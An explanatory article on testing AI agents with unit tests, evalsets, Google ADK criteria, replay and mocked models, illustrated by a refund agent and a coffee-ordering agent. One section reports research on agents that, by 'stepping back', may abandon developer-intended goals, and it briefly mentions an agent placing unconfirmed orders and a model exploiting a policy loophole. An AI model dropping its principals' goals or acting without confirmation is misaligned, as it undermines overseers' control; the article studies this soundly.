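# Unit tests and scenario evalsets for AI agents, including tests of agent reflection

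## Agents, reflection, tests and evalsets

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is any function outside the model, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends email. Because agents act on real systems, their faults can do more harm than bad text. For example, an agent with access to a shop's payments can pay out the wrong sum. Developers test agents before release and after each change, using two practices from software engineering. Unit tests are small automatic checks of one part in isolation. Evalsets are stored collections of scenarios that developers rerun whenever the agent, its instructions or its underlying model changes. Some of these tests cover reflection, in which an agent examines its own earlier work.

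### One run of a refund agent

In this invented example, an agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer writes that the kettle from order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. Ordinary software passes the message to the language model, along with the shop's refund policy and a list of available tools. The model requests a lookup of order 4417. The software runs it and returns the record, which shows one kettle at £30, a £4 delivery charge and delivery nine days ago. The model requests a £30 refund, and the software issues it. Before answering the customer, the model looks up the order again, compares the refund with the policy and finds that damaged goods entitle the customer to the delivery charge too. It requests a further £4 and then writes to the customer.

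The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model. It parses the model's output, runs the tools, keeps the agent's memory and applies rules, so the model never touches the database directly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. Even a good model can refund the wrong amount if the harness leaves the policy out of the model's instructions. The transcript, also called a trace or trajectory, is the full record of the run, including every message, tool call and result. The second lookup and the correction that followed are an example of reflection.

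To turn this into a test, a developer needs a scenario: a database that contains order 4417, the customer's message, and a criterion for success, for instance that refunds on the order total £34 and no other order has changed. One run of the scenario is a trial. The grader is whatever determines whether the trial passed, and it should check the outcome that matters. In Anthropic's example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the user the flight is booked, that outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

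A grader can be code, another language model or a person, and one trial can use several. In a sample refund task, Anthropic combines a code check that the refund went through, a ten-turn limit on the conversation, and a model's judgement of whether the agent showed empathy. Code is cheap and consistent, but it tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary and developers have to calibrate them against human ones. People remain the standard for subtle judgements, but they are too slow and expensive to grade every run.

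### Three meanings of reflection

The refund agent corrected a mistake during the run, but the correction does not carry over to later runs. If another customer writes about a cracked kettle an hour later, the agent may well omit the delivery charge again.

Researchers also use "reflection" to mean a lesson that an agent draws from a finished run and stores. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced stored verbal lessons, using a method with three roles. An actor attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt, sometimes only as pass or fail. A self-reflection model reads the transcript and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor's prompt for the next attempt includes this note. The model's weights never change. The memory usually held one to three notes, because models of the time could process only a limited amount of text.

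Shinn and colleagues tried the method on 134 household tasks in AlfWorld, a text-based simulator, such as finding a spatula in a drawer. Their most successful evaluator there was a crude rule that told the agent to reflect if it had repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds, the agent completed 130 of the tasks, while the same agent without notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. A comparison on question answering better isolates the effect of the notes. An agent that had its latest transcript and a written reflection scored 8 percentage points higher than one that had only the transcript.

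Those scores are out of date, but many later systems build on the design. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) traces systems such as ExpeL back to Reflexion. ExpeL extracts lessons across many tasks and has a model vote them up or down. Shinn and colleagues conceded that their method relied on the model's ability to judge itself, and this weakness remains. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), agents still write lessons into lasting memory based on their own judgement, with no separate check that the lessons are true.

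If the refund agent stores the note "always refund delivery", it will handle cracked kettles correctly but overpay every customer who just changed their mind. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a partial remedy in which the agent must cite specific past episodes for each lesson. That would make a baseless note less likely, but the agent could cite a real cracked kettle and still write a note that is too broad. A tester has to check both whether the lesson is true and whether the agent acts on it in the next run.

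In AI safety research, reflection can mean that an agent reconsiders its own goals. A property of an AI system is called reflectively stable if the system would preserve that property when given the choice to modify itself. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) connects this idea to the more ordinary task of correcting mistakes. The paper describes an agent's plans as a stack, with broad aims at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. The refund agent's stack might have "do what the shop asks" at the top, "settle this complaint under the policy" below it, and "retry the card refund" at the bottom. If the card refund keeps failing, a capable agent abandons it and looks for another way to settle the complaint, which the paper calls stepping back. The paper proposes that an agent should step back whenever replanning from some level of the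 stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next.

The rule has no built-in stopping point, so an agent that applies it at every level will eventually apply it to "do what the shop asks". If the agent would drop that aim after examining it, the skill that makes it good at long tasks also makes it abandon the goals its developers intended. In early experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, Lucassen and colleagues found that the larger and more capable model stepped back in this way more and had less stable preferences. Comparing two models is weak evidence of a trend. A longer essay, also titled *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, gives reasons to doubt the theory. The argument works only if four separate steps all hold, and humans, who are competent at dropping tactics that fail, are notoriously bad at re-examining their higher priorities at the right time.

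There is little direct evidence on what happens when a model reasons about its goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover* reports finding no experiment on this as of September 2025. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) comes closer, with 54 experiments in which six models repeatedly modified themselves. None developed values that favoured deception or harm. But the experiments measured stated values, and an agent that describes itself as honest can still act dishonestly, for example by keeping a customer's £4.

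### Three tests of the same agent

The shop's developers want to know whether the agent handles damaged goods correctly. The simplest tests don't call the model. The refund tool is an ordinary function, so developers can call it directly with order 4417 and an amount of £340, and check that it raises an error and leaves the database unchanged. They can test the parser, the part of the harness that turns the model's text into tool calls, in a similar way, with fixed text as input. These tests typically finish in milliseconds and give the same result every time, and a failure points to a few lines of code. They don't show whether the model would ever call the refund tool with £340.

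To test one decision by the model, the developer gives it a fixed transcript containing the customer's message, the lookup and the returned record. The model produces its next step, and the harness stops before any tool runs. The developer then checks whether the model requested the refund tool with order 4417 and the right amount. About half the test cases in *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025), by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, took roughly this form. LangChain's engineers had found that regressions, meaning new faults in things that used to work, often occur at individual decision points. A single step also uses far fewer tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) than a full run.

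LangChain's *Agent Evaluation Readiness Checklist* warns that single-step tests may break while developers are still changing their tool definitions. A test that starts from a frozen transcript can also miss mistakes the agent would have made earlier. For example, an agent that would have looked up the wrong order can pass because the developer has already put the right one in the transcript.

A full scenario leaves all of that to the agent. The harness loads a fresh copy of the database, a second language model or a script plays the customer, and the agent works until it stops. Code then compares the order database with its expected state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) graded customer-service agents this way. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) names the method final-state evaluation and notes that a single check on the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.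 For example, a refund agent that takes forty steps and is rude to the customer will still pass if the amounts are correct.

Full scenarios are the only type of test here in which the model has to continue from the results of its own earlier choices. They are also the most expensive, because each trial needs many model calls and a clean environment. LangChain records network requests once and replays them in later tests to cut the cost of contacting live services. A failed scenario also gives little indication of where the fault is, so somebody has to read the transcript.

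Practitioners differ on where to begin. The LangChain checklist advises most teams to start with full runs and add smaller tests as needed. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written by Google engineers, suggests picking one recent mistake and checking for the single action that went wrong. That works well for a team that already knows its agent's mistakes, but other teams will probably need some full runs to find them.

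### Exact results and acceptable ones

A unit test of ordinary code can check for one exact result because the same input gives the same result. The refund function, for example, raises the same error every time it receives the same order and the same excessive amount. A language model may respond differently to the same transcript from one run to the next, and even if it were consistent, some tasks would have several right answers. The refund agent can read the policy before or after the order, and it can refund £34 at once or £30 and then £4.

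A test that requires one sequence of calls will fail agents that complete the task correctly in another way. Anthropic reports that agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not anticipate, and recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took. The path still matters in some cases. If a shop's policy requires an identity check before any payment, a run that skips the check should fail even when the customer receives the right sum. Mullen and Gunderman favor strict checks for simple tasks that have one best solution and looser checks on the outcome for more complex tasks.

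Another way to cope without a single right answer is older than today's agents. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, the ancestor of testing language models by capability. Researchers at the time mostly judged a model by its accuracy on held-out examples, a single number that made it hard to see where the model was failing. CheckList replaces the number with a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names, and its columns are types of test:

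- A minimum functionality test, inspired by the unit test, is a set of simple examples that check one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant in the input and requires the output to stay the same.
- A directional expectation test changes something relevant and requires the output to move in a known direction.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a commercial sentiment analysis program, which labels text as positive or negative, and found that it failed 76.4% of a set of simple negation examples. Swapping one place name for another, which should make no difference, changed its label in 20.8% of cases. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who worked without it. The programs date from 2019, so their failure rates are historical.

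The test types still transfer to agents, and invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to write a correct answer for each case. An invariance test might change the customer's name and check that the refund on order 4417 stays at £34. A directional test might move the delivery date back two years, past any deadline in the policy, and check that the agent no longer grants a refund.

### Evalsets and public benchmarks

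An evalset tests one agent, with scenarios based on that agent's tools, rules and users. The agent's developers run it to decide whether a change is safe to release. A public benchmark is also a stored collection of tasks with graders, but researchers use it to compare models. In τ-bench, for example, every model deals with simulated customers under the same rules, in settings such as retail and airline booking. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half the tasks. On the retail tasks, it had a less than 25% chance of succeeding in all eight trials. These figures don't apply to current models.

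Benchmarks and evalsets need different material. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators that tests which are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. It also advises them to watch for saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the high scorers. In an evalset, a scenario that the agent passes every time can still be worth keeping. Developers put such scenarios in a regression suite, where Anthropic expects a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals a fault.

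A high public ranking is weak evidence that an agent will work well for the shop, because the benchmark's retailer has its own refund policy and the tests ran in someone else's harness. Benchmark scores are also hard to act on. Mullen and Gunderman describe developers who run a public benchmark, see the composite score shift by a few percentage points and do not know why. Mullen and Gunderman still recommend benchmarks for checking that the agent completes whole tasks, alongside small behavioural tests that show which action changed.

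## Google's Agent Development Kit: test files and evalsets

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a software framework for building agents. It defines an evalset as a file in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Each case describes a conversation, with the tool calls and answers the developer expects. The shop's developers could store their scenario about the cracked kettle this way.

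### A test file for a light switch

*Why evaluate agents*, the main page of Google's ADK testing documentation, includes a test file for a home-automation agent. The file contains one case with a single turn, meaning one message from the user and everything the agent does before it replies.

| Field | What it holds | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `user_content` | The user's message | "Turn off device_2 in the Bedroom." |
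| `tool_uses` | The expected tool calls, in order, with their arguments | `set_device_info`, with location Bedroom, device device_2 and status OFF |
| `intermediate_responses` | Expected messages from sub-agents on the way to the answer | None |
| `final_response` | The reference answer | "I have set the device_2 status to off." |
| `session_input` | The agent's name, the user's name and the state at the start of the session | `home_automation_agent`, `test_user`, an empty state |

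The intermediate responses matter when one agent delegates part of its work to others. Users may never see these messages, but Google considers them critical for developers, who can use them to confirm that the agents took the right steps. But neither of ADK's default criteria compares them.

The initial state covers only the session, not data stored outside it. Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial that tests a shop's refund agent, keeps the orders in a separate set of mock data. The test script resets this data once and then runs three cases. In one case, the reference answer lists order ORD-102 as already refunded, and in another, the customer asks for a refund on ORD-102. Either the agent is refunding the same order twice, or the case that lists it as refunded depends on the refund case having already run. A developer with several cases needs to reset the outside data before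 each one.

### From test files to evalsets

Test files and evalsets use the same fields, but developers use them differently. Google describes a test file as a form of unit testing. It holds one simple session, and developers run it often while building the agent. An evalset can hold many long sessions. It is better suited to integration tests, which check that several parts work together, and developers run it less often. The boundary is loose in practice, since ADK recognises a test file only by the ending `.test.json`, and the refund tutorial puts three sessions in one such file.

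Test files and evalsets both normally run the real model, so a test file is closer to a short behavioural eval than to a test of the refund function or the parser. The tutorial's three cases took 12.84 seconds to run.

Writing long conversations in JSON by hand is tedious, so ADK lets developers save them from a live chat. The developer chats with the agent in a web interface, opens the evaluation tab and adds the current session to an evalset. They can then edit the agent's replies or delete messages. The tutorial calls the result a "golden dataset", a snapshot of the agent performing correctly.

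Google tells developers to inspect the transcript before they save it, because an agent can guess the right refund amount without looking it up. If a developer saves a session that contains a mistake, the mistake becomes the expected behaviour, and a later version of the agent that gets it right will fail the test.

### Matching the tool calls

If a developer doesn't choose any criteria, ADK applies two. The first compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones and requires a score of 1.0. Google's *Evaluation Criteria* defines three ways to make the comparison:

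- `EXACT`, the default, requires the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, and no others.
- `IN_ORDER` requires every expected call in the expected order, but allows other calls in between.
- `ANY_ORDER` requires every expected call but ignores the order. It suits an agent that runs five searches on one subject, where the order makes no difference.

A turn scores 1 if the calls match and 0 if they don't, and ADK averages the scores over the conversation, so thresholds below 1.0 are easy to misread. The refund tutorial describes its threshold of 0.8 as requiring an 80% match, but a case with one turn can only score 0 or 1, which makes 0.8 as strict as 1.0. In a conversation with five turns, a threshold of 0.8 lets the agent get one turn completely wrong, possibly the one where it pays out money.

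Exact matching can also penalise reflection. The refund agent in the kettle example refunded £30, then did a second lookup and refunded another £4. If the evalset expects one lookup and one refund of £34, this run scores 0, although the customer received the right amount. The looser match types also score it 0, because the agent never made a call for £34.

### Matching the words

The second default criterion compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer and requires a score of at least 0.8. It uses ROUGE-1, a measure from research on automatic summaries that counts the single words two texts share. Google's *MLflow scorers for ADK agents* specifies that ADK uses the F-measure, which combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the reply with the share of the reply's words that appear in the reference. The formula simplifies to:

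score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the reply)

The reference answer in the light-switch test, "I have set the device_2 status to off.", has nine words by this count: I, have, set, the, device, 2, status, to, off.

| Reply | Words | Shared with the reference | Score | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Device_2 in the bedroom is now off." | 8 | 4 (device, 2, the, off) | 8/17, about 0.47 | Fails |
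| "I have set the device_2 status to on." | 9 | 8 (all but "on") | 16/18, about 0.89 | Passes |

The correct reply fails and the false one passes. Their exact scores depend on whether "device_2" counts as one word or two. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* describes a version of the measure that imitates the standard Python package. By default, it replaces every character that isn't a letter or digit with a space, so "device_2" becomes two words. The results in Google's tutorial fit this rule. For example, one answer about headphones scored 0.6829, or 28/41, which is the score when "noise-canceling" and "20-hour" are split at the hyphen and "$120.00" at the decimal point. If "device_2" were a single word, the two replies would score 0.40 and about 0.88, and the same one would pass.

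Lowering the threshold lets more correct answers pass, but it can't solve the problem, because the false reply scores higher than the correct one. The tutorial sets the threshold at 0.5. Its agent's four correct answers scored between 0.55 and 0.68, so all four would have failed at the default. One came from rerunning a session that the developer had just recorded from the same agent. The tool calls matched perfectly, but the new wording scored only 0.56 against the old.

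The tutorial's advice on such failures also understates how harsh the measure is. Its example compares "The refund has been processed successfully." with "I've gone ahead and returned the money to your card." Google gives a score of 0.45 and suggests lowering the threshold to 0.5, but the reply would still fail. The actual score is about 0.12, because the sentences share only the word "the".

The two default criteria together catch more errors than the word count alone. If the home-automation agent had really switched the device on, its tool call would have contained the status ON and failed the exact match. But an agent that switches the device off and then tells the user it is on will pass both checks.

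ADK offers criteria that can catch this. One has a second model judge several times whether the reply means the same as the reference, then takes the majority verdict. Another splits the reply into sentences and has a model check each one against the tool results and the rest of the context, so it needs no reference answer. A good judge should reject "on" under either criterion, but developers have to calibrate it first. Model judges are also slower and cost money, while Google reports that the tool-call and word-overlap checks run in microseconds with no model-call costs.

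### Dice rolls as reference answers

The sample evalset in Google's documentation tests an agent that rolls dice and checks whether numbers are prime. In one session, the user asks for a roll of a 19-sided die. The list of expected tool calls is empty, and the reference answer is "I rolled a 17." The user then asks for two rolls of a 10-sided die and whether 9 is prime. This time the expected calls are two rolls and a prime check. The reference answer gives the rolls as 4 and 7, but the stored message from a sub-agent gives them as 5 and 3.

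Under the default criteria, this sample would reward the wrong behaviour. An agent that uses its tool to roll the 19-sided die scores 0 for that turn because the evalset specifies no tool call, while an agent that makes up a number scores 1. The word-overlap score is also flawed, since "I rolled a 12." shares three of its four words with the reference and scores 0.75, below the threshold, even if the die showed 12. In the next turn, deleting "not" from the reference answer produces the false claim that 9 is prime, yet the altered answer still scores about 0.97.

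Google notes that it removed some fields to make the example readable, so these faults may come from editing rather than the original recording. However, the list of calls for the 19-sided die is still printed, and it is empty. The other calls have no returned values, so a reader can't tell which pair of rolls was real. A documentation sample isn't a fair basis for judging ADK's own test suite, but developers are likely to copy it.

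A recorded answer works as a reference only if the correct answer stays the same from run to run. Dice rolls, stock levels, delivery dates and today's weather all change. A developer can replace the dice tool with a stand-in that always returns 17, so that "I rolled a 17." is always the right answer, or leave the number out of the test and check that the reply agrees with what the tool returned. Neither method fixes the missing tool call, which the developer has to notice in the transcript before saving the session.

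### Replaying a recorded run

ADK's conformance test deals with changing results by recording them. The developer writes a short specification with the user's messages, and ADK runs the agent and saves the interaction. According to Google, the recording pairs each request to the model with its response and each tool call with its result, in chronological order. On later runs, ADK compares the agent's requests, responses and tool calls with the recording, which they must match exactly, according to Google's *CLI Reference*. Developers can set the test to run on every proposed code change and block any change that alters the agent's behaviour.

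Google's *Class ReplayPlugin* documents how replay works in the Java version of ADK. The plugin runs before each model or tool call and can return a response in place of the real call. When that response comes from the recording, the dice rolls are the same every time and the model makes no new decisions. The test therefore covers the harness, and can show whether it still builds the same request, reads the model's output the same way and passes the same arguments to the tools.

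Replay can't show what a new model would do, because it supplies the old model's responses, although Google presents conformance tests as a guard against faults from new models as well as new code. ADK's live mode is meant to evaluate the agent in an active environment, but Google still describes it as work in progress. Replay tests also need maintenance because the agent's instructions are part of each request. Rewording one sentence of the instructions will probably break every recording that includes it, even if the agent behaves just as well.

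Other developers compare less of the run. *replay* (2026), a software package for comparing two recorded agent sessions, compares only the sequence of tool calls to find where the sessions first diverge. It ignores the text because, according to its documentation, two runs of the same task almost always differ in wording. In *Testing ADK Agents with State Validation*, Zhang considers ADK's saved sessions great for regression testing but heavyweight during active development. Zhang's alternative is to run a short, targeted interaction and then inspect the session's state.

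### Simulated users in an evalset

A fixed script fails when the agent asks something the developer didn't anticipate. For example, an agent that needs two pieces of information may ask for them one at a time or both at once. Google's *User simulation* describes cases in which a second model plays the user. The developer writes the opening message and a plan of what the user wants, and the model writes the user's later messages as the conversation proceeds. In one sample plan, the user asks for a roll of a 20-sided die and then asks whether the result is prime, so the developer doesn't have to store a number. By default, ADK stops the conversation after 20 exchanges.

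Google's *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK* explains that one evalset can mix such cases with fixed conversations. ADK can also generate scenarios from the agent's definition.

The developer can give the simulated user a persona, and the choice affects what a passing test shows. The built-in expert volunteers details, corrects the agent's inaccuracies and tries once to troubleshoot an error. The novice waits for questions and never corrects the agent. A test of reflection needs a customer who won't correct the agent, because if the refund agent forgets the delivery charge, an expert may point this out, and the agent can then finish with the right total without having found its own mistake.

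In simulated conversations, developers can't use the criteria that need a reference, including both defaults, because nobody knows in advance what the user will say. Google now lists nine criteria that support simulated users, all of which use a model as judge. One grades the simulated user, because a user who strays from the plan can make a good agent fail. Another lets developers write yes-or-no statements about the whole conversation. In Google's example, the user reveals a health risk late in the conversation, and the judge decides whether the agent went back and corrected its earlier advice. This tests reflection within a run, although the new information strongly hints that something needs correcting.

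### Grading the path or the outcome

By default, ADK grades the path an agent took by matching its tool calls, an approach that Anthropic finds too rigid. Google recommends exact tool-call matching for regression tests that run often, because it is fast and predictable, and suggests looser criteria for other purposes. Much of this disagreement comes from the tests' different purposes. An unexpected path is useful to a developer checking whether an edit changed a familiar behaviour, but it is a poor reason to fail an agent when the test is for whether it can solve the task.

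Anthropic measures success by the final state of the environment, but none of the built-in criteria that Google lists compares a database with its expected state. They examine the tool calls or the replies, or have a model judge whether the conversation achieved its goal. An ADK developer who uses only these criteria and doesn't grade the tool calls therefore has to rely on the wording of the replies or a model's judgment, unless they write their own state check.

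This hardly matters for the light switch, because if the tool works, one call with the status OFF is good evidence that the device is off. In longer tasks, many sequences can lead to the same result, so exact matching will reject more good runs. Developers who stop requiring an exact sequence can still check for waste, because ADK reports the number of tool calls and model calls, the tokens and the time for every case, though it never fails a case on them. Google notes that a jump in model calls usually means the agent is looping or replanning.

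Outcome grading can also be too narrow, because the developer still has to anticipate which outcomes are acceptable. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but its solution was better for the user.

Grading the path an agent takes is justified when the agent could skip a required step without changing the final state. For example, if a customer is who they claim to be, the order database looks the same after a refund whether or not the agent checked their identity, so only the transcript shows the difference. Anthropic's sample refund task requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

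Such a test doesn't need to specify the agent's other steps. With `IN_ORDER` matching, a developer can require the identity check, the refund and the confirmation, in that sequence, and still let the agent look up the order any number of times. This setting would also allow a second refund between the first one and the confirmation, so the test still needs to check the total refunded. The developer can also add a scenario in which the customer is an impostor. If the agent skips the identity check, it will pay the wrong person, and the mistake will show in the outcome.

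Developers also have to decide whether one failed run should stop a release. Google's tutorial runs each case once and shows how to block a deployment if the result is bad. Mullen and Gunderman prefer to track pass rates over batches and advise against blocking code changes on single runs, because the model's behaviour varies. Blocking on a single run makes more sense for a conformance replay, where the model's responses are recorded and don't vary.

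## An ordering agent tested layer by layer without calling the model

ADK's conformance tests use the model's recorded responses to check the harness around them. Lumivate, which makes ordering agents for food and drink brands in South-East Asia, has a test suite that doesn't call the model. Lumivate's agent searches a menu, fills and changes a cart, answers questions about products, applies dietary restrictions and places an order once the customer confirms it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the agent at a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mixture of the two.

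Test conversations with the complete agent are slow. In that study, the median conversation took 73 seconds, and one in twenty took more than three minutes. But ordinary code handles much of what the agent does, and Lumivate's developers can test that code as they would any other function. For example, it recalculates the price when the cart changes and applies the rules for escalating a conversation.

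### Layers, groups and baselines

The developers divide the harness into layers. The ontology layer matches the customer's words to known entities, such as menu items. The intent layer detects signals of what the customer wants, the routing layer directs the request, and the decomposition layer splits a request with several parts into sub-goals. Other layers handle escalation, safety and memory. A defence scan and the code that packages each response span all the layers.

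Each group of test cases covers one layer or one function within a layer. A case passes an input directly to the code and checks the output. For example, a case for decomposition could pass in "two flat whites, and is the oat milk sweetened?" and require two sub-goals, an order and a question.

The stored baseline has 238 cases in 23 groups. In a timed run, 225 cases took 2.39 seconds, or about 10 milliseconds each, so the suite finishes roughly thirty times faster than one typical conversation. It makes no model calls, and the developers run it on every proposed code change. If any group's pass rate falls below its stored baseline, the change can't be merged. The developers run conversations with the real model only nightly and for releases.

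The baseline records whatever the agent did when the developers stored it, so it can preserve a mistake, as ADK's recorded sessions can. Lumivate's developers accept that their suite detects changes but can't show that a layer is correct.

### Seven deliberate faults

To find out whether the groups could be used to locate a fault, the developers broke one part of the harness at a time. They replaced one function with a faulty version, confirmed that the replacement had taken effect and reran the suite. They did this seven times but did not alter the safety layer. They later repeated the experiment with cases written for a second restaurant, Starbucks in Singapore. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the matching group's pass rate fell.

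| Part of the harness | Deliberate fault | First restaurant | Starbucks Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontology | Matches nothing | 94.1 | 100 |
| Decomposition | Finds no sub-goals | 90.9 | 100 |
| Reformulator, which rewrites the customer's message | Returns the message unchanged | 80.0 | 100 |
| Defence scan | Allows everything | 63.2 | 50 |
| Escalation | Never escalates | 50.0 | 100 |
| Out-of-scope gate, which turns away unrelated requests | Never rejects anything | 40.0 | 50 |
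| Intent | Finds no signals | 25.0 | 100 |

Six of the faults were local, with the damage mostly in one group. They lowered the pass rate of the whole suite by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, while the matching group's pass rate fell by 25 to 91 points.

The out-of-scope gate shows how this happens. When the gate stops rejecting requests, 4 of the 11 cases in its group fail. That is 36% of the group but only 1.7% of the suite's 238 cases. (The table gives 40 points because it counts only the cases for the first restaurant.) The fall in the overall rate equals the fall in the group's rate multiplied by the group's share of all cases, so even if all 11 cases had failed, the overall rate would have dropped by less than 5 points.

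A small fall in the overall pass rate is dangerous only if developers tolerate it. Every test in Lumivate's suite passes at baseline, and the results don't vary between runs, so blocking any change that made even one test fail would have stopped all seven faults without any groups. In this suite, the groups mainly help the developer locate the fault.

The problem is more serious for tests that run the real model, because the pass rate varies by a few points from run to run, which can hide a local fault. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) runs the real model repeatedly and reports a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. It estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in the pass rate takes about 100 trials of each scenario.

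The ontology fault spread further than the others. Its own group lost about 95 points, and scores in several other groups fell too, including decomposition, because later layers depend on identifying which menu items the customer means. The intent fault also lowered scores in the product knowledge group. For five of the seven faults, the matching group was the worst hit of the 19 groups, so a developer who started with the worst group would have looked in the right place. For the other two, the matching group was the second worst hit.

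In an early version of the experiment, the developers reused one running copy of the agent for successive passes through the test suite, so orders from one pass were still in its store during the next. As a result, two groups of tests, covering the tools that read data and the rules for recommendations, appeared to be affected by every fault. The developers now start a fresh copy for each pass, which has removed those false signals. Google's refund tutorial risks the same kind of error because it resets its mock orders only once.

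On the Starbucks cases, each of the seven faults cut the score of its matching group by at least half. Six of the faults affected no other group, and the ontology fault again lowered the decomposition score too. This makes it less likely that the first result depended on one restaurant's menu. The Starbucks cases can't show how well an overall score would hide a fault there, because they are few and concentrate on the parts the developers intended to break.

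### Groups with no cases

Lumivate's suite labels a group with no test cases "uncovered" and gives it no score. Such a group has no failures, so a report could otherwise show it at 100%. Four groups were uncovered, including reflective recall, the only group whose name refers to reflection.

Other researchers treat an empty set differently. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, study systems in which several agents hand work to one another. They list everything the system's design declares: its agents, the tools each may use, the tools each must not use, and the permitted handovers. For each list, coverage is

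coverage = items that at least one test exercised ÷ items in the list

and they set it to 1 if the list is empty. A system with one agent and no handovers therefore gets full marks for handovers.

The two rules are compatible because they cover different cases. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's rule applies when there is nothing to test. Lumivate's applies when the layer exists but nobody has written a test for it, which Kahani and Bagherzadeh's formula would score as 0. A developer who copied the formula but counted test cases instead of declared parts would give every untested layer a perfect score.

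Kahani and Bagherzadeh also count a prohibition as exercised only if the harness records a refusal, a redirection or an attempted call. In their airline example, the agent that receives customers must not change seats itself. A test in which the agent doesn't try to change a seat gets no credit, because such a test may not have challenged the restriction at all.

Routing was another of Lumivate's four uncovered groups, and a fault had already occurred there. The agent had sometimes placed orders that the customer hadn't confirmed. The developers then made the check too strict, and in roughly half of the test conversations from that period, the agent placed no order even though the customer explicitly confirmed. The automatic score for live conversations barely changed, and people found the fault by reading transcripts. The missing test would check that, after an explicit confirmation, the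 agent calls the tool that creates an order.

In one batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened because of how the gate was set up, not because an average hid a local fault. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion. A model also judged each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate.

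Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about problems with confirmation or the cart. It had no category for such problems, so it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. These scores can't affect a gate that ignores brand voice, however the developers average or group the results.

### Faults that arose naturally

The developers chose the seven faults themselves and had written each group of tests to detect failures in its own layer, so the decomposition group was expected to fail with decomposition switched off. The more informative results are that the other groups mostly did not change and that the overall rate changed so little. However, the faults each disabled a function completely, while a programmer's mistake is usually subtler and might affect one kind of request in fifty.

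To get closer to real conditions, the developers reintroduced two faults from the agent's history by restoring the code from before each fix. In one, the out-of-scope gate rejected legitimate questions about what the agent could do. In the other, the agent lost track of an item the customer had picked from an earlier list. Neither fault changed the result of any group.

The developers interpret this as the suite reporting nothing about behaviour it doesn't test. That is too generous in the first case. The out-of-scope group has 11 cases, so it wasn't labelled uncovered and would have shown its usual 100% while the gate was rejecting legitimate questions. The label only identifies empty groups, not those that have very few cases or whose cases miss an important part of the layer's job. The group that checks whether the agent keeps to the customer's language and region has one case, and the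 group for health has three.

So there is no evidence yet that the groups can locate faults that arise naturally. The developers say a fair study would need faults discovered after the groups were frozen, and there haven't been enough of them in a single agent's history.

The suite also never calls the model, so an agent can pass all 238 cases and still choose the wrong tool or invent a price.

### Fixed responses in place of the model

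Another approach runs the whole agent but replaces the model. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services, use a mock, a stand-in that has the same interface as the model but returns responses the developer wrote in advance. The harness reads each response, runs the requested tool and records every step. The test then searches the transcript for the expected calls.

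Running the whole loop on a scripted response exposes mismatches between layers that isolated layer tests can miss. Two layers may each pass their own tests but disagree about the format of the data that one sends to the other. When a whole-loop test fails, however, the fault could be in any part of the harness that the response passed through, whereas a failure in one layer's tests narrows the search.

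Developers can easily read too much into a scripted test. A pass shows that the harness carried out the scripted request correctly, but it doesn't show whether a real model would have made that request. In one example, a user asks for events in Munich next week, and the agent should call an event search with the right city and date. Kohl and colleagues suggest replacing the model so that the test can confirm that the agent called the right tool with the right parameters, but the developer chose both when writing the scripted response.

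Their test of a driver-assistance agent deals with this by combining a scripted conversation with the real model. The developer scripts the first part, in which the agent greets the driver, gets permission to diagnose the car, looks up its status and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the test switches to the real model. To pass, the agent must look up the available appointments and book the expected one, giving winter tyres as the reason.

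The script saves the developer from rerunning the conversation until the model happens to reach the right point. It also guarantees that the agent looks up the car's status as long as the harness works, so the assertion that checks for this lookup tests only the harness. The booking assertion depends on what the real model does, so it is a small behavioural eval and its result can vary.

BMW's developers reported that such tests were quick to write and made the causes of failures easier to find. Kohl and colleagues have no figures comparing development with and without the tests, and say that measuring the benefit would require a large study.

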